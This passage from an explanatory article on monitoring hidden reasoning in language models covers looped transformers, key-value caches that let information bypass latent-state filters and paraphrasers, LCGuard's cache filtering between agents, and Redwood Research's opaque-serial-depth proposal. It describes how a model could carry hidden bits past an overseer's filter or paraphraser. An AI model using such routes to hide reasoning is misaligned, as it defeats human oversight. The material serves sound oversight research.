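A memory-saving option in Huginn also lets information bypass the filter. Each loop normally keeps its own key-value cache, which takes up a lot of memory, but this option lets several loops share space. If the model runs eight loops and has space for four, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and when the model starts on the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 5 stored. Information has then moved from a later loop to an earlier one without passing through $f$ or appearing in the text. Each new token can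 extend the chain by four loops, so after 1,000 tokens the model could have carried out about 4,000 loops of successive hidden reasoning, even though no token had more than eight. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. In his statement about Astra, Pachocki doesn't specify whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a whole answer.

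### Reading the state after each loop

An overseer can also run the closing layers on a copy of the state after each loop, which gives a series of predictions $C(s_1), C(s_2), \dots, C(s_r)$. At the end of "12 / 4 =", for instance, the top prediction might be "4" after the first loop and "3" from the second onward. This is a readout, since the next loop still receives the full state.

In informal tests on Huginn, intermediate states decoded into meaningful tokens. This is to be expected in a model trained with varying loop counts, because any loop might have been the last, so the closing layers had to be able to turn every state into a token. In a test on the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could therefore concentrate on the few tokens where the extra loops changed the prediction, though many of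 those changes affected only the phrasing.

The readout gives the model's current prediction of the next word, which may have little to do with the calculation behind it. A state could hold an intermediate result that the model uses three sentences later, even though the state's best match is "the". A list of single words, one per loop, is also much less informative than a written chain of thought. A natural language autoencoder could describe each state more fully, but at about 500 tokens per description, describing 32 loops would take 16,000 tokens for every token the model writes.

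### Why reworded text needs a new cache

Paraphrasing written reasoning also depends on vectors. At each layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores them in the cache. When the model generates a new token, each layer compares the new position with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the stored values, so earlier words affect the new token only through these cached vectors.

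For each token, Llama-3.1-8B caches 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in each of its 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, this comes to about a million bits, while the token itself carries at most 17 bits.

Suppose a model solving the lawn-mowing problem writes "Dividing 12 by 4, we get 3 cuts", and its choice of wording encodes a hidden bit. A paraphraser changes the sentence to "John cuts the grass three times a year". If the system changes only the text, the model continues from the keys and values of the original sentence and still has access to the hidden bit. The paraphrase affects only what the overseer reads.

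For the paraphrase to take effect, the system has to delete the cached keys and values from the first changed word onward, run the new sentence through all the layers, and store the new vectors. It can keep everything before the change, because a token's vectors depend only on the text up to that token. It has to delete even the vectors of later words that the paraphraser left alone, because the model computed them while attending to the old wording. If the paraphraser waits until the model has written five more steps, the hidden bit may already have influenced what those steps state, and no rewording of them would remove it.

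After this, the cache is a function of the question $q$ and the reworded text $x'$ alone. If the paraphraser is ideal, the new cache $K'$ reveals nothing about the original wording $w$ beyond the meaning $m$:

$$
I(w; K' \mid m, q) = 0
$$

The new cache can still hold unwritten content. If the model can work out an intermediate result from the question without writing it down, it will do so again while it reads the paraphrase. But such results can't form a long chain, because the cache never carries information back to a lower layer. It can hold only what one pass through the layers can calculate from the question and the visible text.

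The same reasoning applies to a filter on Coconut's latent states. While the layers compute a latent state, they also store keys and values at that position, and the next step can read these without going through the filter. Rebuilding them doesn't help, because the same input would produce the same vectors. However, information that takes this route also never reaches a lower layer, so a result that needs only one pass through the layers can bypass the filter, but a chain of results that needs more than one pass has to go through it. A developer could close the route by preventing later positions from attending to the latent ones, though a model trained with that access would probably lose accuracy.

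Rebuilding the cache roughly doubles the main model's computation. For a 1,000-token chain of thought in 20 steps, the model generates 1,000 tokens and then processes about 1,000 reworded ones. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so processing the reworded tokens adds about 16 trillion. It adds much less to the waiting time, because the model can process all 50 tokens of a step at once but has to generate them one by one. Most of the added delay comes from the paraphraser, which has to finish rewording each step before the model can continue. If the whole chain were reworded after every step, the model would have to process 50 + 100 + … + 1,000 = 10,500 tokens instead of about 1,000, so it is better to reword each step only once.

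### Models that send each other their caches

Developers often divide a task among several agents, which are copies of a model with different roles. The agents usually write to each other, but they can also pass on their caches, and the receiver then attends to the sender's vectors as if it had read the same text. When a text model works alone, an overseer with the full text and a copy of the model can recompute everything in its cache. But a receiver that has not seen the text gets a detailed record of what the sender has read, including private documents that the sender never mentions.

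Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, built a filter for this situation. It adds a learned correction to each key $k$:

$$
k' = k + W_2\, \sigma\big(W_1 \operatorname{LN}(k)\big)
$$

Here $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales the key, $W_1$ compresses it to a quarter of its width, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_2$ expands the result to full width. Values go through a filter of the same form. A decoder tries to recover each agent's private input from the filtered caches, and the two train against each other. Their alternating updates amount to

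$$
\min_{\text{filter}}\; \max_{\text{decoder}}\; \big[L_{\text{task}} - \beta\, L_{\text{recover}}\big]
$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $L_{\text{recover}}$ is the decoder's error, and $\beta$ sets the importance of privacy.

The table gives results for a chain of four agents based on Qwen3-4B on tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark for how agents handle private information. The leak rate is based on the benchmark's privacy score. Attack success is how often a language model judges that the decoder's reconstruction means the same as the private input.

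| Protection | Leak rate | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 87.1% | 72.0% |
| Training agents to write discreetly | 18.0% | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 15.0% | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| LCGuard | 19.9% | 21.6% | 71.0% |

LCGuard lowers attack success by about 65 percentage points and accuracy by one point, though a separate helpfulness score falls from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding noise protects less against the decoder and lowers accuracy by 30 points. Training the agents to write discreetly protects their text but hardly affects what a decoder can get from the cache.

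The filter is also fast. On another benchmark, agents passing raw caches took 24% as long as agents writing text, and agents using LCGuard took 28% as long. Switching from caches to text, which an overseer could read and reword, would therefore make the system take about four times as long.

The protection is less solid than the table suggests. The formula adds the original key back in, which weakens the restriction that Asif and colleagues expect from the filter's narrow middle. The correction can change the key only along the directions that $W_2$ can produce, at most a quarter of the total. Along the rest, the filtered key equals the original exactly, and a decoder that found those directions could read them as if there were no filter. With a lower $\beta$ than in the table, attack success rose from 28.5% for a small two-layer network to 36.5% for a four-layer transformer, which is still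 far smaller than the agents themselves. Some of the reported numbers should also be treated with caution. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, attack success and helpfulness are identical to three decimal places on two different benchmarks, which is unlikely if they were measured separately.

LCGuard doesn't transfer easily to hidden reasoning either. Its decoder learns from examples of the private input, and an overseer has no such examples of what a model might be hiding. LCGuard is also meant to make a cache harder to decode, whereas an overseer wants everything in it to be readable. Learned changes to a cache could have unintended effects that task accuracy wouldn't reveal, such as changing which requests the receiving model refuses.

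### Limiting depth instead of filtering

A developer who can't filter every route can still limit how much reasoning a model does before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as a written token.

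Redwood Research has turned this into a definition that a company can apply before it trains a model. An operation takes two 32-bit numbers and produces one, and the depth is the length of the longest path between written tokens. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

$$
D \approx \text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{text length} \rceil + 17\big)
$$

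The logarithms appear because adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, which gives a depth of 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. The depth stays at 804 however long the chain of thought becomes, because each written token ends the path. Latent steps don't end the path, so Redwood Research multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. Looping a whole network $k$ times also multiplies its depth by $k$.

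| Model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 800 |
| GPT-2, Coconut with 6 latent states | 4,800 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 10,700 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 21,100 |
| GPT-2, Coconut with 1,000 latent states | 804,000 |

By Redwood Research's count, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. The small Coconut models in published experiments are well below that and matter mainly as forerunners of larger models that could run for thousands of latent steps. Looped transformers are harder to classify, since a 60-layer model looped twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model.

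Under the definition, a path ends only at tokens whose meanings the model learned from human language or similar data, and training must not send derivatives back through them. The 64 invented tokens of Ramji and colleagues don't meet these conditions, and neither do mixtures of token embeddings or a filter that uses a natural language autoencoder to describe each state and rebuild it. Redwood Research argues that if the descriptions are long enough for near-perfect reconstruction, the system works just like one that passes the vector directly, and training may turn the text into an arbitrary code for the vector.

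Depth and capacity therefore measure different things. A codebook of 1,024 entries cuts a latent state to 10 bits, but the model can still reason for any number of steps without producing a word that an observer understands. A depth limit stops long hidden reasoning without anyone having to define when two vectors mean the same thing, but it places no useful limit on the number of bits. A model could still store many short results side by side, or use a single hidden bit to trigger a plan it had already learned.

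The measure also doesn't account for training that makes written reasoning illegible, because Redwood Research wanted a number that doesn't depend on how training turns out. It overrates some designs, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores high because of its long sequences of very small computations. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition. Most importantly, better base models can do more unwritten reasoning at the same depth, so a limit that is safe for one generation of models may be too loose for the next.

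Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to report roughly how depth is distributed across their general-purpose models. The reports would cover all such models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, because interviews with employees and a way for whistleblowers to contact the evaluators could be enough. Companies could also track whether a new design improves performance without a chain of thought by more than its overall gain in capability would predict. The proposal also covers whether agents receive parts of each other's caches, because sharing caches can let agents pass along a lot of hidden information while adding very little depth.
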